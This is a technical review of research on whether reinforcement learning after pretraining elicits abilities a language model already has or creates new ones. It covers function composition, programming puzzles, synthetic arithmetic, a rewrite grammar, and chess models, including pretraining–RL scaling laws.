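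They first taught the model each function separately. The model worked out answers with the function's definition in view, and they then fine-tuned it on its correct answers with the definition removed, so that it had to remember what each function name meant. They then used RL on problems that nest two functions, rewarding only the correct final string. They used one group of functions for RL and another for testing. For any two test functions f and g, the model had therefore learned each one but had never trained on f(g(x)), only on combinations of other functions.

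That practice was essential. After RL on single functions, the model was about 90% accurate on single functions, but below 25% on two and near zero on three or more. When RL included pairs, accuracy rose from 5% to about 30% on three nested functions and from 1% to 15% on four, even though the model had never practised on more than two.

On problems with five nested functions, the pass@k lead of the model trained on pairs over its starting model grew from 4 points with one attempt to about 25 points with 1,024, the opposite of the trend Yue and colleagues found. On problems with one or two functions, the lead shrank as attempts increased. The same training run therefore looked like elicitation on easy problems and creation on hard ones.

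Before RL, more than half of the model's failures on three-function problems came from ignoring the nesting altogether. RL on pairs eliminated this mistake, and most of the remaining ones were errors in applying a single function. The skill also carried over to Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. A model that had learned basic Countdown by SFT solved 17% of three-number puzzles before RL on the string task alone and 35% afterward. A model without the basic Countdown training failed completely.

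It is less clear that the model learned to combine functions from scratch, because Llama's pretraining data almost certainly included a lot of code with nested functions. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) point out in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* that RL may have amplified patterns of composition the model already had.

A later paper, *Select and Improve* (2026), supports their caution. It applied RL to chains of three to five small algebra problems, with each result feeding into the next. RL helped a great deal if the earlier SFT had included two-problem chains, but otherwise it brought no improvement, even though the model could solve each problem separately. Qu's digit experiments with the two Qwen models had ended the same way. One likely reason Yuan and colleagues got a different result is that their model could already solve some two-function problems before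 RL, so it had successes to learn from, whereas a model that goes straight to three-problem chains may have none.

Work on more ordinary mathematics also suggests that models need practice in combining skills. In *OMEGA* (2025), RL raised accuracy on separate skills above 69% in many cases, but the models rarely solved problems that required two skills together. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined existing problems in pairs for training. A 4-billion-parameter model then averaged 69.4% on three-part problems, compared with 40.3% after RL on the original problems. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the figures were 78.4% and 58.5%. These are averages over eight attempts, so they don't show whether the models were unable to solve the longer problems before training. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that training on combined tasks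 also improves the separate skills, but that training only on separate skills may not be enough for models to combine them.

Some combinations of skills are harder to learn than others. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, tracked the expressions that models wrote for Countdown during RL. The models learned balanced expressions, such as (a + b) × (c + d), before deeply nested ones. They later solved puzzles with more numbers and used expression shapes absent from training, but they remained unreliable on expressions with most of the operations nested on the right.

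### Problems the starting model never solved

Sun and colleagues looked for problems on which a model failed completely and tried to find a form of RL that would work on them. They adapted Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. They wrote new puzzles and a new programming language for the game, so no model could have seen solutions in pretraining.

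In one family of puzzles, the model has to write a program that accepts every tape containing a certain sequence of colours. Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts at each. GRPO with a pass-or-fail reward made no progress, because no program passed.

Sun and colleagues then gave partial credit for the share of test cases that a program handled correctly. The model began to improve, but progress stopped after about 100 steps, with fewer than 1 in 10,000 programs fully correct. They then returned to an early point in this training and switched back to the pass-or-fail reward from there. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps, then climbed abruptly to nearly 100%. They call this "grokking", a term for sudden improvement after a long plateau.

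A likely explanation for the plateau is that partial credit brought the model to the point where full solutions occasionally appeared, and ordinary RL could then amplify them. Each step sampled 768 programs, so a success rate of only 0.1% would supply about three correct programs every four steps. Judged by what the model could solve within 128 attempts, the whole process created a capability, with help from the extra information in the test cases.

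Practice on a related family of puzzles, which also involved matching patterns of colours, could replace partial credit, but practice on an equally difficult family that treated the colours as binary digits could not. On a harder family, the rate of full solutions stayed at zero even with partial credit.

Sun and colleagues also trained a model to write programs that simulate bouncing balls. After RL on separate features, such as gravity or a moving container, it solved 60–70% of problems with certain new combinations of those features, up from almost none. It still solved almost no problems that required a different kind of idea, such as recognising a starting position that makes the motion repeat perfectly.

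### Varying what the model learned in pretraining

The most direct way to test how RL depends on pretraining is to vary the pretraining. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, trained 100-million-parameter models from scratch on artificial word problems, each built from a known number of arithmetic operations. They counted an answer as correct only if every step was right, so lucky guesses didn't count.

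In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues pretrained a model on problems with 2 to 10 operations, then trained it with GRPO on problems from one of four ranges, from 7–10 operations up to 17–20. On problems like those in pretraining, RL improved single-attempt accuracy but never pass@128, the same pattern Yue and colleagues found. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could sometimes solve in 128 attempts, raised pass@128 both on that range and on problems with 15 to 20 operations, where the base model had scored close to zero. The largest gain was 42 points. Zhang and colleagues call the 11–14 range the model's "edge of competence" and conclude that RL extends a model's abilities only when the training problems are neither too easy nor too hard.

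A second experiment put the same arithmetic in different story settings, such as animals in a zoo or teachers in a school, and varied how often one of the settings appeared in pretraining. In pretraining, the model saw problems of every length in the common setting but only the simplest, with two operations, in the rarer one. RL then used both settings equally, with up to 20 operations. When the rarer setting made up 0% or 0.1% of pretraining, the ability to solve longer problems did not transfer to it during RL. At 1% or more, the model learned to solve even 20-operation problems in the rarer setting, with gains of up to 60 points in pass@128.

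This requirement is larger than it looks, since 1% of 10 billion tokens is about 100 million. The result is hard to classify as pure elicitation. The model had seen only two-operation problems in the rarer setting, and many of its correct solutions to longer problems were structured differently from those it had learned in the familiar setting. Pretraining supplied the vocabulary and basic steps, and RL taught the model to use them in longer solutions.

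Zhang and colleagues also divided a fixed amount of computation between mid-training and RL. The combination beat RL alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems. Using most of the computation for mid-training gave the best single-attempt results on problems with 11 to 14 operations, while using most of it for RL worked better on problems with 15 to 20. They suggest that mid-training may explain why Qwen models respond to RL so much better than Llama models. If so, researchers who start from Qwen may credit RL with gains that mid-training made possible.

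### How new moves emerged in a rewrite grammar

Abdulsalam and colleagues went further and classified every step a model took. They built an artificial language of 20 letters, in which each letter can expand into one or more longer strings and each of those strings can contract back into its letter. They pretrained a small model on random chains of single expansions and contractions. In RL, the model had to contract a long string to one target letter. It earned a reward of 1 if its output followed the required format and ended in the target letter, whether or not the steps in between were valid.

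The model could write at most 256 tokens. In the easiest group of test problems, a solution that applied one rule at a time fit within this limit. In the second group, such a solution was one step too long, in the third it was two steps too long, and in the fourth and fifth it was longer still. To solve the problems in these last four groups, the model had to find a shorter solution.

With 1,024 attempts per problem, the pretrained model solved 17.5% of the 80 test problems, including 10 of 16 in the easiest group, three in the second, one in the third and none in the two hardest. After RL on only the three easier groups, the model could solve problems from the two hardest within 16 attempts.

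At first, RL made the basic steps more reliable, and most successful solutions applied one rule at a time. After about 5,000 rounds of training, the model began to merge steps. Suppose that "ae" contracts to "c" and "bc" contracts to "a". Applying one rule at a time turns "bae" into "bc" and then "a". The model started to write "a" directly, which Abdulsalam and colleagues call a macro contraction. By about round 12,500, macro contractions outnumbered basic steps. Later, the model also learned to apply two unrelated rules in different parts of a string at once.

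Reuse then made the new moves reliable. The model discovered new macros fastest near round 10,000, but it also kept reusing earlier ones, and by the end most of the macros it used were old. It no longer had to find a new macro by chance on each problem. Abdulsalam and colleagues compare this to chunking, the process by which chess experts come to treat several pieces or moves as a unit.

With a higher length limit, a pretrained model might have solved some of the hard problems one rule at a time, so the experiment doesn't show that they were beyond it in principle. RL created a shorter method, but whether it also created the ability to solve the problems depends on how much a model may write. Strategic play often has similar limits, such as a clock or a cap on thinking.

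Whether the shortcuts appeared still depended on pretraining. When contractions were rare in the pretraining chains, RL never reliably produced macros. Abdulsalam and colleagues then made contractions more common overall without making them follow one another as often, which barely helped. The model needed to have seen long runs of consecutive contractions. A test of component skills like the one Qu proposes could miss this difference because it would check each rule separately.

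### Why fine-tuning on successes levelled off

The grammar study also tested rejection fine-tuning, in which the model writes several answers and is then trained on the correct ones with SFT. Rejection fine-tuning used the same problems and reward as GRPO. It improved faster at first but then levelled off, while GRPO kept improving, and the gap was widest on the hardest problems.

The fine-tuned model was not short of new ideas. It produced many shortcuts, but most of them were invalid. Because the reward depended only on the format and the last letter, an answer could contain an invalid step and still succeed. Fine-tuning copies the whole answer, including the bad step. GRPO also learns from the failures. Abdulsalam and colleagues show that, leaving aside details such as the caps on updates, GRPO encourages or discourages a type of step according to the sign of

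(share of successful answers that contain it) − (share of failed answers that contain it)

Suppose two of four answers succeed, and an invalid shortcut appears in one of the successes and both of the failures. The shortcut's rate among successes minus its rate among failures is 50% − 100%, which is negative, so GRPO discourages the shortcut. Fine-tuning uses only the two successes, and half of them contain the shortcut, so the model learns to use it.

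With unlimited samples and very small updates, the two methods would push the model in the same direction. The gap comes from repeatedly copying small batches of imperfect answers. Yuan and colleagues saw a similar gap in their string task. After rejection fine-tuning on pairs of functions, the model solved 15% of two-function problems and at most 2.6% of three-function problems, compared with 64% and 27% after RL. They didn't isolate the cause, so the explanation from the grammar may not apply there.

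### The same effect in Qwen3-4B

The grammar model was tiny and its macros were fixed strings, so it might have memorised them. Abdulsalam and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B, which had to simplify logical circuits. XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true, so B XOR B is always false, and A XOR (B XOR B) simplifies to A. An initial round of SFT taught the model to simplify one gate at a time, using examples that never merged two steps. The gates had meaningless names so that the model could not fall back on logic it had already learned.

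Before RL, the model solved 39 of 40 circuits that fit within a 128-token limit, but rarely solved longer ones even in 1,024 attempts. After GRPO, with 16 attempts per circuit, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of the 40 circuits in each of the four harder groups, respectively. Every step in these solutions was logically valid, and every solution used at least one macro.

The macros also worked on circuits with new variable names. In all 42 test circuits where the two macros required in training were relevant, the model applied them correctly. It applied a closely related one, which training had never required, in 7 of 9 circuits. It never used a simplification with a different structure, which was relevant in 11 circuits. The model could apply the operations it had learned more widely, but only to similar cases.

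### Why the results differ

Zhang and colleagues argue that the two sides have mostly studied different problems. Standard mathematics benchmarks resemble material from pretraining, and base models can already solve most of them with enough attempts. Before RL, the 7-billion-parameter model that Yue and colleagues trained could solve 96.2% of one benchmark when given 256 attempts at each problem, which left almost no room for improvement. Yuan and colleagues make a similar point and add that an average over a mixed benchmark can hide a gain in one skill.

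Room for improvement can't be the whole explanation, though. On the 821 competition problems, the same starting model failed on 31% with 256 attempts, and RL did not reduce that share. Training sampled eight answers per problem, so a problem that the model fails 256 times in a row will almost never produce a reward. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) identifies this as the central weakness of standard RL.

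The successful experiments all provided intermediate steps. Yuan and colleagues used pairs of functions, Zhang and colleagues used problems slightly longer than those in pretraining, and Sun and colleagues used partial credit. In the grammar experiment, 60% of the RL problems came from the easiest group. Each model could earn rewards early and then apply what it learned to problems it had previously failed. When a model lacked the basic material or early successes, RL usually achieved nothing.

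The evidence that RL can create capabilities is therefore real but narrow. It comes mostly from small models and artificial tasks, with test problems closely related to the training problems. In these experiments, RL created new ways of combining or compressing skills that earlier training had supplied. Several experiments also began with models that had already been through SFT, so they measure what RL adds to a partly post-trained model, not what post-training as a whole adds to a base model.

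This means an evaluator can take little reassurance from a base model failing a dangerous task 1,024 times if the model has the component skills and somebody can supply a series of easier tasks leading up to it. Testing the model on those easier tasks as well would be more informative, because later RL can build on its successes there.

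## Chess models trained from scratch

Unlike the tasks in the mathematics and puzzle experiments, chess involves an opponent, and small models can learn it from scratch with modest compute. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Li, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained language models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on chess alone. They varied the amount of pretraining, then trained the models further with SFT and RL. Because they chose all the games and puzzles, they knew exactly what each model had seen before RL began.

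### From human games to puzzles

The pretraining data were games that people played in 2022 on Lichess, a chess website. The full collection held 54 billion tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of 81 that contains no words. Four tokens describe each move: the piece, the square it leaves, the square it reaches and a flag for special cases such as check. The players ranged from beginners to masters, with Elo ratings (the usual measure of chess strength) from about 800 to 3000. Li and colleagues removed every game that reached a position used in their puzzles, so the models could not have memorised the answers.

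Each puzzle is a position with a single best line of play. To make examples for SFT, a pretrained 200-million-parameter model proposed eight first moves in each of 33,000 puzzles and played out several continuations from each move. These continuations together formed a reasoning trace made entirely of chess moves. A checker such as Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human, then picked the best continuation as the answer. SFT taught every model to write such a trace and then choose one line as its answer.

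SFT may have created some abilities in the smaller models, because it gave them outside help. The checker's judgement was new to all of them, and the proposals came from a model ten times the size of the smallest one that later went through RL. The study's findings about RL concern what RL added after SFT.

RL used GRPO on about 62,000 puzzles, with eight attempts at each. Of these puzzles, 70% came from the two easiest of five difficulty bands. The model played one move at a time, and the training program supplied the opponent's reply. The reward was 1 if every move matched the solution and 0 otherwise, so a model that finds each move of a three-move solution 80% of the time earns the reward in about half its attempts.

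The penalty for moving away from the starting model was tiny (β = 0.001), so RL was limited mainly by which solutions the model sampled.

Li and colleagues tested the models on 1,480 other puzzles, rated from 800 to above 2400. The overall scores exclude the hardest band because the models rarely solved puzzles in it.

### What size and data did before RL

Every model went through the same SFT, so differences between them at that point come mainly from their size and pretraining. pavelslab-nyu's *Chess-SFT-Models*, the project's release of its models after SFT, lists their scores. These are some of them:

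| Parameters | Pretraining tokens | Solved in 1 attempt | Solved in 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 million | 0.53 billion | 3.0% | 21.4% |
| 20 million | 53 billion | 10.6% | 49.8% |
| 200 million | 0.53 billion | 16.8% | 56.0% |
| 200 million | 53 billion | 36.5% | 81.0% |
| 680 million | 0.64 billion | 18.1% | 55.2% |
| 680 million | 48 billion | 43.4% | 81.4% |

Trained on about half a billion tokens, the 680-million-parameter model was barely better than the 200-million-parameter one. Trained on about 50 billion, it was clearly better when given one attempt but no better when given 16. At least in this range, a larger model needed more games to make use of its extra parameters.

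### The joint law

Li and colleagues ran RL on models of four sizes, from 20 million to 680 million parameters, starting from different points in pretraining. They fitted one formula to the 36 combinations:

R = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log10 C_RL − log10 C_ref)

R is the share of puzzles the model solves on a single attempt after RL. L is its pretraining loss, which measures how badly it predicts moves in human games it has not seen. N is the number of parameters, T is the number of pretraining tokens, and C_RL is the computation spent on RL. C_ref is a fixed reference amount, 10^20 arithmetic operations. A model that receives this much RL has a predicted score of f(L), because the bracket is then zero. Each tenfold increase in RL computation adds g(N, T) to the predicted score.

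The first term changes steeply with the loss, so a small improvement in predicting human moves goes with a large improvement in solving puzzles after RL. In the fit for medium and hard puzzles, cutting the loss from 0.50 to 0.45 raises the score at the reference amount from 24% to 43%.

Models with lower loss tended to score higher after RL at every level of RL computation. The strength of the rank correlation, which compares only the order of the models, rose from 0.93 at the lowest level to 0.99 at the highest. However, the results at the highest level are partly extrapolated. By the study's formula, even a 5,000-step run of the 20-million-parameter model used less than a tenth of the reference amount of RL computation, so its score at that level comes from extending a fitted line.

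The second term, g, is the pace of improvement. It rises roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of pretraining tokens, with a correlation of 0.84. Ten times more pretraining data added 1.6 to 1.9 percentage points to the gain from each tenfold increase in RL computation, and ten times more parameters added 0.4 to 1.4 points. Models with more pretraining started ahead and improved faster, so RL widened the gap between them and models with less.

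The law predicts how much RL will help, but not whether it does so by eliciting abilities or by creating them.

### How well the law predicts

Li and colleagues tested the law by forecasting each run from the other 35. The typical error was about 2 percentage points when they used only the model's size and amount of data, and it fell to 1 point when they supplied the measured pretraining loss. The law was worse at predicting the shape of each curve. Without the measured loss, its forecast for the median run fitted worse than a flat line at that run's average, although a flat line is hard to improve on when the curve is nearly flat.

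Forecasting a larger model's results from smaller models was also harder. Leaving out all the runs at 680 million parameters raised the typical error to 4.8 points. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, which covers mathematics models of up to 72 billion parameters, gives another reason for caution. It found that larger models learned more efficiently from RL, but this advantage tended to level off as models grew.

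The law's straight line is also only a local approximation. Longer RL runs tend to follow an S-shaped curve, and the line describes the part before the curve levels off. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that forecasts from such a line were reliable in mathematics up to about twice the computation used to fit it, but varied more in coding and planning.

Only the 20-million-parameter models trained long enough to estimate where their puzzle accuracy would level off. The estimates ranged from 12% to 47% of puzzles solved and were higher for models with lower pretraining loss. Weak pretraining in a game may therefore limit what RL can achieve in it. *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* (2025) gives the same explanation for why general language models stay far below expert level in chess.

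### Dividing computation between pretraining and RL

A developer with a fixed budget has to decide when to stop pretraining and start RL. For the 20-million-parameter model, the best share for RL rose from 5% to 32% as the total budget grew. The fitted law shows a similar trend when model size can also change, with the best share rising from about 20% at the budget where a 50-million-parameter model became the best choice to about 28% at the budget where a 680-million-parameter model did.

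At small budgets, a poorly pretrained model gained too little from RL to make up for the pretraining it had missed. At larger budgets, further pretraining brought diminishing gains, so additional computation was better used for RL. The exact percentages matter less than the trend, because somewhat different splits gave almost the same score. The percentages are also shares of arithmetic operations, and the same number of operations can take quite different amounts of time in pretraining and RL.

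These shares are for a single attempt at each puzzle. When the models had 16 attempts, RL helped the 20-million-parameter model, mostly early in training. The larger models' scores stayed nearly flat and sometimes fell slightly, and extra pretraining often raised them more than extra RL did. The small model may have gained more partly because its RL runs were longer. In *Chess-RL-Models*, Pre2Post-Chess-RL's release of checkpoints from RL, the longest runs are 5,000 steps at 20 million parameters and 2,000 steps at 680 million.

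Some of the flatness is expected, because pass@16 hardly changes when a model becomes more reliable on puzzles it already solves fairly often. To raise pass@16 much, RL has to help with puzzles the model almost never solves, without making the model worse at others.

### Three changes in move choice

Li and colleagues tracked how the probability of each legal move in the test positions changed as one 50-million-parameter model went through 750 steps of RL. They averaged the probabilities over 128 reasoning traces per position. Before RL, this model solved 18.4% of puzzles in one attempt and 60.9% within 16 attempts, according to pavelslab-nyu.

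They first tested whether RL only sharpened the model's preferences. Sharpening raises every move's probability to the same power, α, and rescales the results to add up to 1. An α above 1 makes likely moves more likely and unlikely ones less likely without changing their order. The best-fitting α rose from 1.05 after 50 steps to 1.35 after 750, but even then sharpening explained only 17% of the overall change, so RL was also reordering the moves.

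The study sorts these changes by whether the correct move is among the model's three most likely moves before and after RL. Three of its categories matter most:

- **Amplifying a correct move.** The correct move was already in the top three, and its probability rises.
- **Raising a rare correct move.** The correct move was outside the top three with a probability below 5%, and it enters the top three. Li and colleagues call this "tail discovery".
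- **Reinforcing a wrong move.** The correct move stays outside the top three, while the wrong move that the model originally preferred becomes more likely.

On easy puzzles, RL mostly amplified correct moves. On harder ones, it more often made rare correct moves more likely, but it also reinforced wrong moves more often. Other positions fit none of these patterns, including some where the correct move dropped out of the top three.

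In one puzzle from the hardest band, the winning move is from b6 to e3. After pretraining, the model gave about 95% of its probability to a different move and almost none to the winning one. SFT spread the probability over many moves but left the winning move's probability low. RL then made the winning move the most likely, although a wrong move kept a substantial share. SFT was important because it removed the model's near-certainty about the wrong move before RL began.

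RL reinforced wrong moves, which helps explain the flat pass@16 scores. If a correct move's probability falls from 4% to 1%, its chance of appearing at least once in 16 attempts falls from 48% to 15%. Losses like this can cancel the gains from rare correct moves that became more common. One possible cause, which Li and colleagues did not test, is that most of the training puzzles were easy, so RL may have strengthened habits that work on easy positions but fail on hard ones.

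### Does raising a rare move count as creation?

The study's 5% threshold is too high to show that the model found something it did not already have, which is what "discovery" suggests. The table gives the chance that a move of a given probability appears at least once in 8, 16 and 128 attempts. Training used 8 attempts per puzzle.

| Starting probability | 8 attempts | 16 attempts | 128 attempts |
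|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 28% | 48% | 99.5% |
| 1% | 8% | 15% | 72% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 1.6% | 12% |

A move with a 4% probability turns up at least once in 16 attempts about half the time, and almost always in 128. Post-training that makes such a move common is elicitation. A move would need to start at about 0.3% or less to be missing from 16 attempts 95% of the time. Some of the moves in the study may have started that low, but the study groups all moves below 5% together, so its results don't show how many.

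The definition is also loose because it requires the correct move to enter the top three, but not to become more likely. Suppose a model gives three wrong moves probabilities of 40%, 30% and 20%, and the correct move 4%. If RL changes the wrong moves to 85%, 9% and 1% and leaves the correct move at 4%, the correct move rises to third and counts as discovered. This is a concern because RL concentrated the model's choices on fewer moves overall.

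There are also two arguments for creation. First, none of the test positions appeared in training, so the model had learned something from other puzzles that helped it recognise good moves in new ones. Second, a solution can be much rarer than any of its moves. Three correct moves with a 4% chance each would appear in sequence about once in 15,600 attempts. If RL made all three common, it could create a solution from moves that it had only elicited. But if this happened often, pass@16 should have risen clearly, and in the larger models it didn't.

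*Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) found no improvement in the range that Li and colleagues call discovery. It used self-play RL to improve a strong chess network, which is not a language model and chooses moves without writing out any reasoning. RL helped the network with puzzles where the winning move had been its second or third choice, but recovered no solution to which the original network had given a probability of less than about 5%. This result doesn't rule out discovery in language models, because training lasted only about 2,000 steps and the main method deliberately kept the network close to its starting preferences.

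Studies of language models in mathematics give similar evidence. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) used a stricter threshold of 1% and examined positions in the text where RL had strongly changed next-token probabilities. With one training recipe, only about 5% of the RL model's preferred tokens at these positions had a probability below 1% before RL, and with another almost none did. *Steepest Paths First* (2026) found that RL moved probability towards correct answers the model could already produce, rather than sharpening everything equally, while scores with many attempts stayed flat. So even if RL does more than sharpen, it may not create new abilities. The reweighting formula also changes the order of answers when a less likely one earns a higher reward.

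The chess results are best explained by RL eliciting moves that the SFT model already made, but rarely, along with some learning that carries over to new positions. RL may also have created solutions to a few of the hardest puzzles. To find out, researchers would need to give the SFT model hundreds or thousands of attempts at each puzzle that only the RL model solved.

### Wider search and better predictions of the opponent

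The reasoning traces consist of moves, so Li and colleagues could check which moves the models considered. After RL, the models tried more alternatives at each point, were more likely to include the correct move among them, and more often chose the best line they had considered. Their predictions of the opponent's replies also improved, though less than their own moves did.

Predicting the opponent's moves is the most strategic part of the task, and the models were weak at it after SFT. On a single attempt, models trained to write out traces did worse than models trained only on the answers. When Li and colleagues replaced the opponent moves in a trace with the correct replies and let the model continue, its score improved, so some of its mistakes came from expecting the wrong reply. RL reduced this weakness, which is some of the study's best evidence that RL improves a strategic skill as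 well as the choice of final answer.

RL did not make the models search deeper. Li and colleagues report that the models still struggled with lines of more than five moves, and their measurements show that the difficulty began before that point. They checked whether the models' traces contained the first one, two, three or four steps of the solution. RL made this more common at every depth, but the gains shrank sharply as depth increased. Even after 1,000 RL training steps, few of the 50-million-parameter model's traces contained all four solution steps. Because a mistake anywhere in a line meant no reward, the model rarely had anything to learn from when solutions were long.

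### Puzzles are not whole games

A puzzle is a narrow test of strategy because it has one correct line and the player knows there is one to find. In a game, a player also has to choose between quiet moves, defend, and notice when a winning line exists. The opponent's replies in the puzzles were also fixed, so the models never had to adapt to a particular player's weaknesses and did not face the self-play cycles that can arise when both sides learn.

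Skill at puzzles may not carry over to games. Miłosz and colleagues trained one version of their network only on puzzles. It made the largest tactical gains in their study but lost about 260 Elo points in playing strength. Under the usual Elo formula, a player rated 260 points below an opponent can expect to score about 18% of the points against them. Li and colleagues report puzzle scores but no game results, so their models might have become weaker players as they got better at puzzles.

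The models were also small, with at most 680 million parameters in the RL experiments, and they all used one reasoning format. During SFT, Li and colleagues extended the models' context length but mistakenly left out the intended adjustment to how the models track token positions. SFT scores improved when they corrected this, especially for small models, so some of RL's gains in those models may have come from making up for the mistake.

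### A check on mathematics

To test whether the law applied to ordinary language, Li and colleagues pretrained a model with about 1 billion parameters, mostly on mathematical text. They took 14 versions of the model, pretrained on between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens, and gave each the same SFT on worked solutions, followed by RL on about 25,000 problems for up to 3,000 steps.

As in chess, versions with lower pretraining loss scored higher after RL, and the pace of improvement rose almost linearly with the logarithm of the number of pretraining tokens. This makes it less likely that the link between pretraining and RL depends on something peculiar to chess, such as its tiny vocabulary or the synthetic traces.

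However, the check covered only part of the chess study. All 14 versions came from a single pretraining run at one size, so they cannot show the effect of adding parameters. The scores were for single attempts, so they cannot show whether RL made any new problems solvable. Li and colleagues also did not repeat the analysis of rare and wrong moves, the part of the chess study most relevant to whether post-training elicits or creates capabilities.

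## Teaching chess to general language models

Li and colleagues' models had learned only chess before RL began. A general language model starts RL with much less chess knowledge, because chess games and commentary are a small part of its pretraining text. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* (July 2025), Hwang, Lee and colleagues tested whether RL could make up the difference.

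### RL on 19,200 positions

Training started from three base models: Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The training set had 19,200 positions from Lichess puzzles. Each prompt listed the legal moves and gave the position as a FEN string, a line of text that records where every piece stands. The model had to write out its reasoning and then choose a move. The training algorithm, GRPO, compared eight of the model's answers for each position.

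Hwang and colleagues tried two rewards. The first was 1 for the puzzle's best move and 0 for any other. The second was graded: it was the chance of winning after the move, as estimated by a chess network with 270 million parameters, so a move that left a 67% chance earned 0.67. This network solves 95.4% of Lichess puzzles, so its scores gave the models access to expert judgement. The graded reward also helps GRPO when all eight answers are wrong, because wrong moves can get different scores and the advantages are no longer all zero.

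The graded reward usually worked better. The right-or-wrong reward failed completely for the smaller Qwen model and for Llama, although even random guessing should have produced some successes to reinforce. In a position with 30 legal moves, eight random guesses include the best one about 24% of the time. But rewarding a lucky guess teaches a model little about why the move was good. One answer from the Llama model trained with the right-or-wrong reward was a long string of unrelated words.

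Models trained with the graded reward generally also beat versions trained by SFT to name the best move without reasoning. But none solved more than 25–30% of the test puzzles, which required every move of the solution to be right, while chess models rated 1800 solve 66.5%.

### A shortage of chess knowledge

Hwang and colleagues suspected that the models didn't know enough chess to benefit from RL. To check, they gave each model a position and one to five legal moves, and asked for the FEN string of the resulting position. All three base models and their instruction-tuned versions scored 0%. One misplaced character makes the whole string wrong, so the test can't distinguish a model with a rough idea of the board from one with no idea.

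In a second test, the models had to choose the better of two moves. The instruction-tuned models scored between 52% and 54%, when guessing would give 50%. The base models scored lower, at 13% to 43%, probably in part because they often failed to answer in the required format.

Other results from the same study also point to a lack of knowledge. When the prompt left out the list of legal moves, the models learned nothing useful from RL. They also learned much less when they had to write moves as pairs of squares, such as g1f3, than when they used the notation of chess books, where the same move is Nf3. Hwang and colleagues think this is because chess-book notation is more common in pretraining text.

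Perhaps the models knew enough chess but didn't know how to analyse a position. To test this, the researchers fine-tuned the two larger models on 1,000 examples of reasoning by OpenAI's o3, which compared candidate moves and explained the tactics. The models then wrote fuller analyses, but after RL with the graded reward their accuracy levelled off about where it had without the examples, or lower in Llama's case.

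### Does the plateau show a limit of RL?

Hwang and colleagues infer that RL can't supply domain knowledge missing from pretraining, and they suggest that RL works in mathematics because pretraining covers it well. Their diagnostic tests show that the models lacked chess knowledge, but not that this caused the plateau, because the researchers never supplied the knowledge and then repeated the RL. A thousand analyses can probably teach a model a style of reasoning, but not how to keep track of the pieces.

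The training was also short, with 150 updates of 128 positions each, so each model saw every position once. Longer training might have produced a late jump like the one in Sun and colleagues' programming puzzles, which came after hundreds of steps with little progress. The largest model had only 8 billion parameters, and chess was the only game. RL also worked better on the instruction-tuned version of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model than on the base version, so the plateau depended partly on which version was trained.

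The most direct way to test the inference is to teach a model more chess before RL. *Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation* (Tang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) did this with Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which initially solved almost none of the test puzzles. Stockfish supplied the best line of play for about 40,000 other puzzles. Google's Gemini 3 Flash then wrote a short explanation for each, as if it were finding the line itself. SFT on these explanations raised the share of correct first moves to 40.9%, and RL then raised it to 48.1%.

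The RL stage used a right-or-wrong reward, the kind that had failed for two of Hwang and colleagues' three models. Tang and colleagues argue that SFT has to come first because RL needs a model that is sometimes right. The finished model, C1-4B, outscored Gemini 3 Flash, which had written its training text and scored 40.8% on its own. Stockfish's solutions had supplied knowledge that Gemini lacked.

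This supports half of Hwang and colleagues' inference. RL alone may not provide the missing knowledge, but pretraining isn't the only other source. However, the 48.1% counts only first moves, so it can't be compared directly with their 25–30%.

Puzzle scores may also overstate what C1-4B learned. *Generalization or Memorization?* (Tang, 2026) trained a model with 25 million parameters to give the best move in a position, mostly using 13 million puzzle positions. The model found 70.3% of the correct first moves across 20 types of puzzle, compared with 53.6% for C1-4B on a different sample of the same types. This small model can only solve chess puzzles, so a high score need not reflect general understanding of the game. Other researchers later had C1-4B play 32 full games against chess programs, and it lost them all.

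### Which SFT data prepare a model for RL

*How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu, 2026) compares different kinds of chess training. The researchers started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the instruction-tuned version of one of the base models Hwang and colleagues used. When they asked it for a move without listing the legal ones, it gave a legal move only 8% of the time.

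Some of their datasets were mostly prose, such as another language model's successful answers or a chess program's search written out in words, while others had almost none. In "Best Move", the model named the best move. In "Best Line", it gave the next four to six moves by the two sides and then the change in Stockfish's evaluation. Each of the smaller runs used 15 million tokens of SFT, followed by RL on about 8,000 problems.

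The table shows two of the tests. In one, the model picks the best of five moves, so guessing would score 20%. The other scores each legal move the model makes by its rank among the available moves, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best.

| SFT data | Best of five, after SFT | Best of five, after RL | Move rank, after SFT | Move rank, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another model's successful answers | 29% | 34% | 0.63 | 0.60 |
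| Search written out in words | 25% | 35% | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| Best Line plus other data | 29% | 38% | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Best Move plus other data | 31% | 41% | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Both mixtures, 120 million tokens | 31% | 62% | 0.58 | 0.83 |

Training on Best Move and Best Line worked best, especially with small amounts of all the other data mixed in. One reason may be that their examples contain little except moves and evaluations, which are hard to predict without understanding the position. The written-out search contained many stock phrases. After brief training, a small test model could predict 71% of the tokens in the written-out search almost with certainty, compared with 24% for Best Line.

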